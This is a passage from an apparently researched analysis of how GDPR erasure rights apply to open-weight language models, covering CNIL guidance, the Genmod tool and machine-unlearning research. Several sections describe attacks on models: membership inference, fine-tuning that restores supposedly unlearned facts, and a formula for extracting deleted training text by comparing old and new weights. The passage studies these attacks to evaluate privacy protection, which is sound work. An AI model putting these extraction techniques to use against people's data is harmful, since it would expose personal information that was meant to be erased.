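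Neither court had to decide what Meta owes a person who asks it to erase data from a finished model. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI brought a collective action in Germany in February 2026, seeking damages for users and better safeguards for people whose data Meta had used. There appears to have been no judgment in that case by December 2026. If SOMI wins damages, Meta can pay them without changing or recalling any weights.

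## The French regulator's guidance and its tool for tracing models

The German courts left open what a developer owes someone who wants their data erased from a finished model. France's regulator, the CNIL, has addressed this question in some detail. Under its guidance of January 2026, the developer looks for the person's data in the model and weighs the harm the data could do against the cost of a remedy. The developer then retrains the model or, if that would be disproportionate, filters its output. Publishing the weights largely rules out filtering. The CNIL has also built Genmod, a tool for finding derivative models, but it only covers models listed on Hugging Face.

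### Looking for Mia's data

Suppose Mia Müller writes to the developer whose open-weight model was trained on the web page that calls her a liar. The developer first has to determine whether the model is anonymous. The CNIL expects that it usually is not, so Mia has rights over both the training data and the weights. The CNIL recommends that the developer tell her whether it understands her request to be about the training data or the model, since it might delete the page from its dataset and leave the model unchanged.

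Requests are easier to handle for the training dataset than for the model. If the dataset is too big to search by keyword, the developer can index the addresses of the pages it collected and ask Mia for the address of the page that contains her data. But the GDPR does not require the developer to keep every address. A developer that cannot identify people also doesn't have to keep its training data just to answer requests, although it can't retrain the model without that data.

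If the developer still has the training dataset, it can find Mia's page there and then check whether the model has memorised it. If not, it has to infer what the model might have retained from the kinds of data it used, and test for that. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative models set up a standing procedure for this testing, with a list of carefully chosen prompts. Mia can supply some prompts, such as the first half of an article for the model to complete. The developer can also try a membership inference attack, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data.

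If the developer finds the person's data, it must confirm this to her. If she has asked for a copy, it should show her examples of the outputs. Often the developer will find nothing but be unable to rule out memorisation, and the CNIL then recommends telling her that the model may have memorised her data. This answer is honest, but it doesn't identify any specific data she could ask to have erased. The developer may also be able to show under Article 11 that it cannot identify her in the model, which is the loophole that worries Graßhoff and colleagues.

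Graßhoff and colleagues do see a difficulty for developers, because attacking the model to find Mia's data might expose other people's. This objection is much weaker if the developer only calculates the probability the model assigns to sentences Mia has sent in, since that produces no text about anyone else.

In June 2025 the CNIL and several French public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, launched PANAME, an 18-month project that may produce better tests. It aims to build software that assesses whether a model processes personal data. The CNIL's *PANAME* lists the obstacles, including the lack of a standard framework for such tests and the amount of work published techniques need before a company can use them. Even a good general test might not help Mia. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a measure of how much a model leaks overall may not settle one person's case.

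### Weighing harm against cost

If the model does reproduce the accusation, the CNIL says that the developer's obligations depend partly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could cause. Its examples of harmful output include wrongly attributing a crime to someone and describing a living person as dead. The developer can invoke its freedom to conduct a business in response, and the strength of that argument depends on whether a remedy is feasible and how much money, computing, staff time and energy it would take.

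The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a large language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users what positions certain public figures hold, and one of these people asks the developer to erase their data. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, insurance companies use a model trained on real claims that its developer did not anonymise because doing so would have made the model perform worse. A claimant discovers that the model answers some questions with information about the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must in principle propose a solution.

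The claimant had not objected to being in the training data, and the CNIL does not count this against them. The Cologne court, by contrast, gave considerable weight to the fact that Meta's users could object before training.

The two cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters most. The public figure's information is accurate, already public and of general interest, while the claimant's is private and financial. The CNIL mentions the cost of retraining only in the first case. Mia's case falls between them, since she is a private person and the accusation is false and harmful, but the model is large. Given the CNIL's examples of harm, the developer probably could not reject her request entirely, though it might be entitled to refuse to retrain.

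The legal basis for considering cost is open to challenge. Article 17(1) has no exception for expensive erasure, and Article 17(2) mentions cost only in connection with informing other controllers. The CNIL reasons that the right to erasure mostly follows from the right to object, which already involves a balance against the controller's compelling grounds. This reasoning works if Mia relies on an objection, but it is less convincing if the developer processed her data unlawfully, because that is a separate ground for erasure and requires no balancing.

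Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, took a stricter view in 2023. They argued that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method had a theoretically proven guarantee. The CNIL's reading is more workable, because under the stricter view a single valid request could oblige a developer to repeat all of its training. But the CNIL's reading is guidance, and a court could disagree with it.

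The CNIL also warns developers that they will have to grant some requests they can refuse today if techniques for finding and removing data improve. It would therefore make sense for the developer to keep a record of Mia's request. With a published model, however, a technique invented later would only help with copies whose holders were willing to replace them.

### Retraining or filtering

The CNIL considers retraining without Mia's page the most effective remedy. The developer does not have to retrain for each request and can handle several together in the next round. If that round falls after the one to three months that the GDPR allows for a response, the developer may be able to use an output filter in the meantime.

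A filter can also be the long-term solution if retraining is disproportionate. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data in any output, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist needs protection, and it could change the pattern of the model's answers in a way that helps someone work out who is on it. A developer that released such a list with published weights would disclose the names to everyone who downloaded the model.

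The CNIL recommends filters only if the developer can show that they are effective and impossible to circumvent. A company that hosts its own model might meet this standard. The CNIL's 2024 analysis *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* notes that users of published weights can remove a filter deliberately or disable safeguards by accident when they fine-tune the model. The developer may then have to retrain and update the published version, unless this would disproportionately infringe other rights and freedoms.

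Once the weights are published, the developer's only remedy is therefore the expensive one, which it may be able to refuse because of the expense. Mia would then get less from the developer than from a company running a hosted chatbot, which would at least owe her a filter. The CNIL does expect the developer to give businesses that deploy the model the means to filter its output. That would help with a chatbot built on the model, but not with someone who runs the weights without a filter.

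Neither remedy is satisfactory in all cases, so the CNIL asks developers to anonymise their training data or, if they cannot, to make sure the finished model is anonymous.

If the developer ignores Mia, she can complain to the CNIL. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) counts 14 decisions that year against organisations that had disregarded requests for erasure, objection or access. The CNIL made these decisions under a simplified procedure, which is meant for straightforward cases and caps fines at €20,000. A dispute about the contents of a language model is unlikely to be straightforward. Under the ordinary procedure, fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which would give a large developer more reason to respond.

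### Telling people who hold copies

If the developer retrains the model, what it must do next depends on how it has made the model available. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three situations.

| Who has the weights | What the developer must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer, which offers the model as a service | Replace the model on its own servers | Removing the data from the model in the first place |
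| Recipients the developer knows | Inform each of them under Article 19, unless this is impossible or disproportionate. According to the CNIL, also supply the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it | Sending very large files |
| Anyone who wants them | Take reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to inform other controllers of the request | Finding out who they are |

A contract with known recipients can go further than the GDPR by requiring a company to delete the old file by a certain date, and it can bind a company outside the EU. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform every recipient of a published model, and mention that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

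But Article 17(2) requires only reasonable steps, which need not include a message to every holder. The developer could easily put a notice on the download page and mark the old version as out of date. The CNIL similarly recommends announcing updates publicly and encouraging people with earlier versions to delete or replace them. A notice that named Mia and described her request would draw attention to the accusation, so the developer should only tell people to install the new version.

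Graßhoff and colleagues note that Article 17(2) has no equivalent for correction. If Mia asked the developer only to correct the statement, she could not use Article 17(2) to have the public informed and would have to rely on Article 19.

Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the ones in ordinary software, but doubt that anyone could enforce its use. They also worry about network traffic. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, although everyone who has the model has already downloaded a file of that size once. A more basic problem is that weights are only numbers and cannot download updates. The mechanism would have to be part of the software that runs them, and users can choose different software.

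An update can even create a new risk. Graßhoff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers compared a model before and after unlearning and recovered the deleted data from the difference. One of these studies used simple models, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work on a large language model. The operator of a hosted service can take the old version offline, but anyone who kept a copy of a published model could compare it with the new one.

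Finally, a new version does not update models already derived from the old one. A company that fine-tuned the old weights on its own documents would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights. Someone has to find the company's model before they can tell the company this.

### What Genmod finds

The CNIL released Genmod in November 2025 to help with this search. It grew out of a research project that Berkouk and Charles (2025) described for the regulator's innovation lab in *Open source AI project*. They wanted to know how to identify the models that might contain someone's data once the data had appeared in a training dataset. They planned to build a family tree from a table of all the models and datasets published on Hugging Face. The table records details such as the author, publication date, licence and number of downloads.

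A user enters a model, and Genmod finds its ancestors (the models it came from) and its descendants (the models it contributed to). The CNIL published a faster version in August 2026, with an English interface and weekly updates. A search through all generations now takes about 20 seconds on average. The detailed results list the most downloaded models first, and it would be sensible for Mia to begin with those.

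The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, a notice that accompanies the tool, describes four ways to make one model from another. They are likely to affect memorised text differently:

- **Fine-tuning** may or may not overwrite what the model had memorised.
- **Quantisation** rounds the weights so that they take up less memory, for example from 32 bits each to 16. Each number changes only slightly, so memorised text will probably survive.
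- **Adapters** are usually small sets of extra weights that someone trains to work with the original model. An adapter may contain nothing about Mia, but a person who uses it normally needs the original too.
- **Merging** combines several models, for instance by averaging one layer of each. The result may keep, weaken or lose what either of them had memorised.

Genmod does not test for any of this. Mia can use its list of descendants to see which models might contain the accusation, but somebody would still have to try her prompts on each of them. The list could be long, since Hugging Face hosted two million models in September 2025. New derivatives can also appear quickly. About two weeks after Meta released its first LLaMA model in 2023, a team at Stanford University published a fine-tuned version called Alpaca. If Mia had sent Meta an erasure request on the day LLaMA came out, Alpaca would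 have been out before Meta's one-month deadline to respond.

The search for ancestors may be more useful to her. People usually come across a false statement in a finished product, and they seldom know which models went into it. If Mia can learn the name of the model behind a chatbot, she could use Genmod to trace it back to the developer that trained on her page, which might be able to retrain. But a business has no general obligation to publish its derivative model, and Genmod can't trace a model that hasn't been published.

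The tool has other gaps, most of which result from its source. It does not cover copies on private computers or models shared on other sites. It presumably also misses a link when a publisher does not declare which model they started from. None of the four methods covers a model trained on text that another model generated, although such text could include the sentence about Mia.

The Hugging Face listings are also personal data, because they identify people who publish models. Berkouk and Charles explained that these people could object to the project's use of their data or ask for its deletion. If enough of them did, parts of the family tree might be missing.

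### Holders whom no notice binds

Even if Mia and the developer could find every copy, some of the people who hold them, such as the hobbyist covered by the household exemption, would have no duty under the GDPR to act. In its 2024 analysis, the CNIL asked whether the exemption might also cover private volunteers who contribute to an open-source project. If so, Mia might have no rights against them over the models they upload. The CNIL left the question open, but it is hard to describe offering a file to everyone on the internet as a purely personal activity.

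Many holders outside the EU are not bound either. An American company with a chatbot for European customers has to deal with Mia's request, but a Brazilian company that uses the same model only for customers in Brazil normally does not. Brazilian law may give her separate rights.

The model's licence could in principle bind both the hobbyist and the Brazilian company. The CNIL suggested adding a clause that obliges users to take account of people's requests. But it would be as hard to enforce as a ban on extraction, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have accepted the licence.

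### Advice for developers who publish weights

The CNIL does not oppose open models. Its *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024), a draft sheet on open-source models, treats the benefits of openness as a factor in deciding whether a developer can rely on legitimate interests, provided the developer adopts safeguards. One benefit for Mia is that she or a researcher can use the weights to test whether the model has memorised her data, without needing the developer's cooperation.

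Most of the safeguards have to be in place before release. In its 2024 analysis, the CNIL put anonymising or pseudonymising the training data first. It also proposed competitions in which outsiders try to attack the model, and automated tests that look for information about particular people. For example, if the training data contain Mr X's address, a test could prompt the model with "Mr X lives in ...". The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) adds that developers can let people object before training, or have their data erased from the dataset, even where the law does not require it. These measures matter more for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer has little control over an open model after release.

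The CNIL advised that when developers publish a model, they set up a way to receive later requests and a channel for telling users about updates. It also considered having developers ask people for contact details before they download the weights. It acknowledged that this goes against the spirit of open source, but noted that some developers already do it, including Meta with its Llama models on Hugging Face.

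A developer that collects email addresses from people who download its model would find it hard to argue that informing them was impossible or disproportionate. For those people, its legal position would be closer to that of a developer with known recipients. The list would miss anyone who got a copy from them, and some people might give false details, but it would still be much more useful for notifying people than a download counter.

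### The guidance that has not appeared

The CNIL described its 2024 ideas as work in progress and asked for comments on its draft sheet. In its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), published that June, it announced that it would replace the draft with a more detailed sheet on how an open release can comply with the GDPR. A month later, it promised to issue recommendations in the second half of 2025 on the responsibilities of everyone in the chain from developer to user, including for open source.

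The recommendations did not arrive on time. The January 2026 guidance on people's rights still described a sheet on dividing responsibilities between developers and deployers as coming soon. In April, the CNIL's plans for the year again included clarifying how the GDPR applies to non-anonymous models, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. The CNIL's English-language list of publications, *Artificial intelligence*, includes the Genmod update but no recommendations on open models among its newest entries, which run from May to 3 December 2026.

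The existing texts are least clear about what a developer must do when retraining is too expensive and a filter would not work, so the delay matters most there. The 2024 analysis comes closest to addressing this question, but the CNIL warned at the time that the conclusions were likely to change.

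## Unlearning experiments and what they removed

The CNIL lets a developer refuse to retrain a model if the cost would be disproportionate, so Mia Müller's prospects depend partly on whether a cheaper method could remove her data. The methods practical for large language models mostly seem to hide information without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, restored at least 88 percent of a model's accuracy on facts it had supposedly unlearned. Full retraining does remove the data, but when the weights are public, someone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one and recover some of the deleted text.

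### Retraining from scratch

Exact unlearning guarantees that a model is no different from one that was never trained on the chosen data. The simplest method is to delete the data and train a new model.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as exact if it produces the same probability distribution over possible models as training without the deleted data. The definition uses a distribution because training software processes data in a random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights.

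Nobody can confirm the removal just by looking at the weights, because models with different weights may have had the same training data, and identical weights may have come from different data. The guarantee comes from the removal procedure, so Mia would have to trust the developer's account of it or persuade a regulator to check.

Retraining also removes only what the developer takes out of the dataset. If three other sites copied the page about Mia and the developer deletes only the address she sent, the new model can learn the accusation from the copies. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for photographs. A request to delete pictures of someone might or might not cover a family photo, or one with that person in the background.

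### Retraining only one part

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. For each query, the system combines the outputs of all the models, for example by majority vote. Mia's page is in one shard, so only the model trained on that shard needs retraining.

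If a million training documents are split into 20 shards, removing Mia's page means retraining on about 50,000 of them.

Slicing reduces the cost further. Within a shard, the developer adds the documents a slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition. If Mia's page arrived with slice 40, the developer goes back to the weights saved after slice 39 and continues without the page. With R slices, the expected cost is this fraction of retraining the whole shard:

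2/3 + 1/(3R)

For 50 slices, the fraction is about 67 percent. Removing the page now takes about as much compute as training on 33,700 documents, roughly a thirtieth of what full retraining takes.

The saving shrinks when the developer handles many requests together, because they fall in different shards. For K requests, N documents and S shards, and leaving slices aside, the expected number of documents to retrain on is:

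N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

In this example, ten requests would require retraining on about 401,000 documents. Sixty requests would require retraining on about 954,000, so the developer might as well retrain on everything.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight unlearning requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by over 19 percentage points.

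The researchers greatly reduced such losses by starting from a model already trained on public data and using SISA only for later training. This wouldn't help Mia, because her page would be in the original web data, which the guarantee would no longer cover.

Developers rarely use SISA for large language models. Bogen and colleagues explain that it must be built into training from the start, so it can't be added to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B, and that it is very expensive at this scale. The ImageNet result also suggests that language models each trained on a twentieth of the text would be noticeably worse. The savings assume that each piece of data is in only one shard, but copies of a web page could be in several. A developer that published such a system would have to publish 20 sets of weights, and users would have to run all of them for every answer.

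### Lowering the probability of a text

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights to bring the model close to what retraining would have produced. The basic method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Training raises the probability of each text in the dataset, and gradient ascent lowers it for the texts the developer wants to remove, known as the forget set. In the notation below, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the continuation y after the prompt x. The developer adjusts the weights to make this quantity, averaged over the forget set, as small as possible:

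L_GA = average of log p(y | x)

Suppose the model gives "lied" a probability of 0.9 after "Mia Müller has". The logarithm of that probability is about −0.1. It falls to −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and to −9.2 at 0.0001. Because the logarithm has no lowest value, the method keeps changing the weights long after the accusation has become very unlikely, and the model also uses those weights for everything else it does. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. In its experiments, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish.

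Many developers of unlearning methods add a second term that rewards good predictions on a retain set of other texts. Zhang and colleagues changed the first term instead. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses the ratio r between the probability the changed model gives to the text and the probability the original model gave it. The developer minimises:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + rᵝ)

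Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss approaches zero as r does, and cannot go lower. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with its strength multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). If β is 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. The method therefore nearly stops once a text is unlikely. When β is close to zero, NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

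Both methods act on particular wordings. Making "Mia Müller has lied" unlikely does not necessarily make "Mia Müller is a liar" unlikely. Similarly, the edited GPT-J still answered "Trump" when Nolte and colleagues rephrased their question about the president.

### Two hundred invented authors

To judge an approximate method, researchers need to know what the model would have been like without the data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, covering details such as birthplace, parents' professions and books, and the researchers fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these fictional authors. The researchers chose this design to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, which is fairly close to Mia's position.

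The benchmark's model utility score measures how well the model still answers questions about real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors. Its forget quality score measures how closely the model resembles a reference model fine-tuned only on those remaining authors.

Forget quality is calculated from a truth ratio for each question about an author targeted for unlearning. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer and writes five similar answers that are wrong. The ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the reworded correct one, with an adjustment for length. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.5, and the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model with no information about the author should have a ratio nearer 1. The rewording matters because a model may no longer repeat the original sentence but still give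 the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

A statistical test then compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is close to 0 if the two sets of ratios clearly differ and can be as high as 1 if they don't. Zhang and colleagues use 0.05 as the threshold for success. This is a fairly weak standard, because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. It is weakest for two authors, because the test then uses only 40 questions.

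None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective. NPO, published three months later, was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half the authors or more; earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of them. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors with almost no loss of utility. In the same comparison, NPO reduced utility by 17 percent on average.

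Unlearning can also go too far. In some runs in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), forget quality peaked and then fell as training continued. Nothing in particular would make a model that had never seen Mia's page avoid the word "lied" after her name, so an unusually low probability for that word could suggest that someone had deleted something.

*Stable Forgetting* (2025) addresses the instability of gradient ascent by training small additional sets of weights and passing them through a sine function, which limits how large they can grow. It reports improving the balance between forgetting and retaining by up to eleven orders of magnitude across several benchmarks, including TOFU, on models with up to 8 billion weights. TOFU scores forgetting with a p-value, which can be extremely small. A rise from a trillionth to a tenth would be an improvement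 of eleven orders of magnitude, but it would only take a model from clear failure to just past the threshold.

A higher score in one paper does not necessarily mean a better method, because researchers use different models, remove different numbers of authors, and choose when to stop training. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports each method's results at the point in training where its forget quality was highest. A developer handling Mia's request would need a model trained without her page to find that point, and a developer that had such a model would publish it instead.

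In September 2026, unlearning methods still involved a trade-off between removing information and preserving a model's general abilities. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests thirteen unlearning methods on AI agents, methods that change the weights risk severely damaging those abilities. Methods that intervene while the model is running avoid this damage but may leave the information in place. *K-Bench* also criticises most tests of the weight-changing methods for assuming that a model's answers to a set of questions reveal everything it still knows.

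### Tests of whether the information is still there

Anyone who holds published weights can fine-tune the model as well as query it, and a short round of training may bring back what the developer suppressed. Bogen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers restored a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards, after unlearning had suppressed it, by training the model on harmless, unrelated text.

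Such results can be hard to interpret if the new training text overlaps with the forgotten material. A model that answers correctly after reading related documents may simply have learned the answer again. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule this out:

1. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, and divided them into five groups of 157.
2. They made the model unlearn all five groups.
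3. They fine-tuned it on four of the groups, as an attacker who knew those facts could.
4. They tested it on the fifth group.

If the unlearning had removed the fifth group from the weights, training on the other four could not bring it back. Correct answers about the fifth group therefore mean that the information was still in the weights.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on material the model should keep, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal signals when a prompt concerns the unwanted topic. One set of facts was the years of 20th-century events, and two others came from existing multiple-choice tests, one of them on hazardous knowledge. The results include only cases in which the model lost no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on other material.

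Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the result was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method. Guessing accounts for some of this, because the questions were multiple-choice, but it cannot explain results this close to the original model's. In one series of runs on historical dates, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, and fine-tuning still recovered the forgotten dates.

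The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery remained high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods. That may be little better than guessing, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2 percent accuracy after the same procedure.

This matters for TOFU because the model also learns about its fictitious authors through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that the changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easier to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, a good TOFU score overstates how well a method would remove Mia's page, which the model learned in its original training.

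They also express their standard for removal mathematically. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if the mutual information between the two is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, someone who examined the new weights would learn nothing about the answer. Their experiment can show that a method fails this standard, but not prove that it succeeds. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not reveal the others. They tested one way of hiding facts by storing birthdays in the first half of the model's layers and then training only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and the attack quickly raised it to 83 percent.

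A company that hosts a model can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, or test each fine-tuned version before making it available. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, and someone may undo the unlearning by accident. For example, if a local newspaper fine-tuned the model on its archive to help reporters with research, the model might again become more likely to generate the accusation against Mia, even if the archive never mentioned her.

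Compression could have a similar effect. People often round a model's weights to four bits so that the model runs on a home computer, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight within a group. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418, and the available values are 0.1 apart. Both numbers round to 0.4, so the change disappears. If this happened to most of the changed weights, the compressed model would behave much like a compressed copy of the original. Larger changes would be more likely to survive rounding, but also more likely to damage the model. The developer can check for this by compressing the unlearned model in several common ways and repeating the test prompts on each version. A company that runs the model only on its own servers needs to check only the version it runs.

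### Comparing the old version with the new

Full retraining passes all these tests because the new weights contain nothing from the deleted page. But the old weights still contain information from it, and comparing them with the new weights can make that information easier to extract. Earlier studies cited by Graßhoff and colleagues had compared models before and after unlearning, one of them using simple models. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried this comparison on two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B.

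Their attacker has both versions and the beginning of a deleted text. At each step, both models give a probability for every possible next token. The attacker favours the tokens that have become less likely, because the drop suggests that the deleted text contained them. For each token, the attack calculates this score and picks the highest:

score = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

The number w controls how much the difference counts. Suppose that after "Mia Müller has", the old model gives "moved" a probability of 0.4 and "lied" 0.2, while the new model gives 0.4 and 0.01. Using the old model alone, the attacker would choose "moved". If w is 2, the score is the logarithm of p_old² / p_new. This fraction is 0.4 for "moved" and 4 for "lied", so the attacker chooses "lied". To avoid nonsense, the attack ignores tokens to which the old model gave an extremely low probability.

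Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on BBC news articles, TOFU's fictitious author profiles or biology papers, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. They also tried the attack on simulated medical records. The attacker had the first half of each news or biology text, or the question from each TOFU entry. The table gives the share of deleted texts for which each approach recovered all of the rest.

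| Data | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Simulated medical records | Not specified | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

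The retraining clearly worked, because the new version alone revealed almost nothing. But an attacker with both versions could extract between 14 and 178 percent more than from the old version alone. The gain was largest when the old model had memorised the texts moderately well, and smaller when more training had made it memorise them better. For the medical records, the attacker might know only a patient's name, date of birth or the date of a visit.

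The researchers also found that the amount of deleted data made little difference to the attack. So combining many people's requests in one round of retraining, as the CNIL suggests, would not hide Mia's page among the others. Even adding ten times as much unrelated new text as deleted text made the attack only slightly less successful. Adding random noise during training weakened the attack, but enough noise to cancel the advantage left the model barely better than before the fine-tuning.

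The experiment repeated only the fine-tuning, and both versions started from the same original model. A developer removing Mia's page would have to repeat the original training, and random differences between the two runs could obscure the effect of one page. The model would also usually have seen the page fewer than two or three times, the number of passes in this experiment. The attack might recover much less as a result, but a developer shouldn't assume it would if many sites had copied the page.

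An attacker can also compare versions of some hosted models, if the company reveals token probabilities and the attacker saved them before the update, but the company can at least stop revealing them. When a company asks people to update published weights, attackers also learn that there is a difference to look for.

Deleting one person's data can expose other people as well. If the page about Mia also named two colleagues, the comparison could recover the page's information about them, even though they had not requested deletion. Unlearning may also affect people whose data stay in the model. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that it can reduce performance more for some groups than for others, which could conflict with the GDPR's principle of fairness.

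Publishing a corrected version is probably still worthwhile for Mia. The accusation harms her most when ordinary users see it, and those who update will no longer see it. A patient whose records were in the training data might prefer that the developer not draw attention to them, since the main danger would come from someone deliberately looking for them.

### Whether unlearning satisfies Article 17

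Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 researchers in computer science, law and policy, argue that unlearning combines two aims that the law may treat differently. One is to remove the effect of particular training data from the weights, and the other is to stop a model from producing certain outputs, but achieving either one does not guarantee the other.

A filter or a method like NPO can make the accusation unlikely to appear while the information stays in the weights. If Mia's complaint is that the developer had no right to train on her page, only retraining without the page would address it. But retraining doesn't control what the model outputs afterwards. The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still produce something very like him because the training data included people's own photographs, for example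 from Disney parks. A model retrained without Mia's page could also generate a damaging claim about her based on patterns learned from data about similar people, or discuss the original page if a user pasted it into the prompt.

Bogen and colleagues want judges and regulators to decide what a developer's best efforts should include, and then assess whether it took reasonable steps, without expecting perfect results. For instance, a developer might have to remove the specific data and suppress related outputs, but not face a massive fine if the model still occasionally produced something similar. They compare suppression to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from its European search results without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

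This approach is sensible when perfection isn't possible, but it doesn't fit the text of the GDPR very well. The phrase "reasonable steps" appears only in the duty to inform other controllers, not in the duty to erase. Bourtoule and colleagues conflate the two duties when they say the right requires companies to take reasonable steps to achieve erasure. The CNIL's proportionality argument better supports the more lenient reading, though mainly for requests that follow an objection.

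Even on the lenient reading, a developer has to show that its steps achieved something. Graßhoff and colleagues note that approximate methods can leave traces, so the developer must verify the result, and that there is no standard way to do this. Deeb and Roger's experiment is a good candidate for testing a method in general, but it measures average accuracy over many facts. To apply it to Mia's accusation, the developer would need similar facts that it had also unlearned, and the obvious source would be other people's erasure requests. The developer would then have to train a test model on the data those people wanted deleted.

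Publishing the weights also changes which steps are available. Bogen and colleagues point out that each business using the model has to build its own filters. The comparison with Google therefore fails, because no single operator decides what all the model's users see. A court that asked only for reasonable steps could still expect more from such a developer before release, when the developer can choose the training data and limit how much the model memorises.

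## Apertus and VaultGemma, two open models designed around privacy

Two open-weight models released in September 2025 were meant to contain little personal data from the start. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss public project, filtered the training text and changed the training method so that the model would not memorize long passages. They also promised an output filter for later erasure requests, but were still not offering one in July 2026. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the effect of any one stretch of training text on the model. This protection works without the cooperation of people who hold copies. But it weakens quickly for anyone mentioned in several places in the training text, and VaultGemma performs about as well as a model from 2019.

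### What the Apertus team removed before training

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. David Rosenthal, the lawyer who answered Hamburg's paper, was one of the project's advisers. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone with the weights can undo safeguards added after training, so the team took its main precautions while preparing the data, as some developers do with dangerous material.

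The Apertus team began with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages they may collect. The team looked up this file for the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This eliminated about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones. If the team couldn't retrieve a site's file, it kept the site's pages.

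This helps Mia Müller only if the operator of the site that calls her a liar has opted out. She can't opt out herself, and an operator who is also her accuser has little reason to. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the next version, that if a page owner "opts out this year", the team also excludes earlier crawls. But according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), version 1.5 used the same January 2025 list, although its training data run to April 2026, so the list would miss a site that first opted out between those dates.

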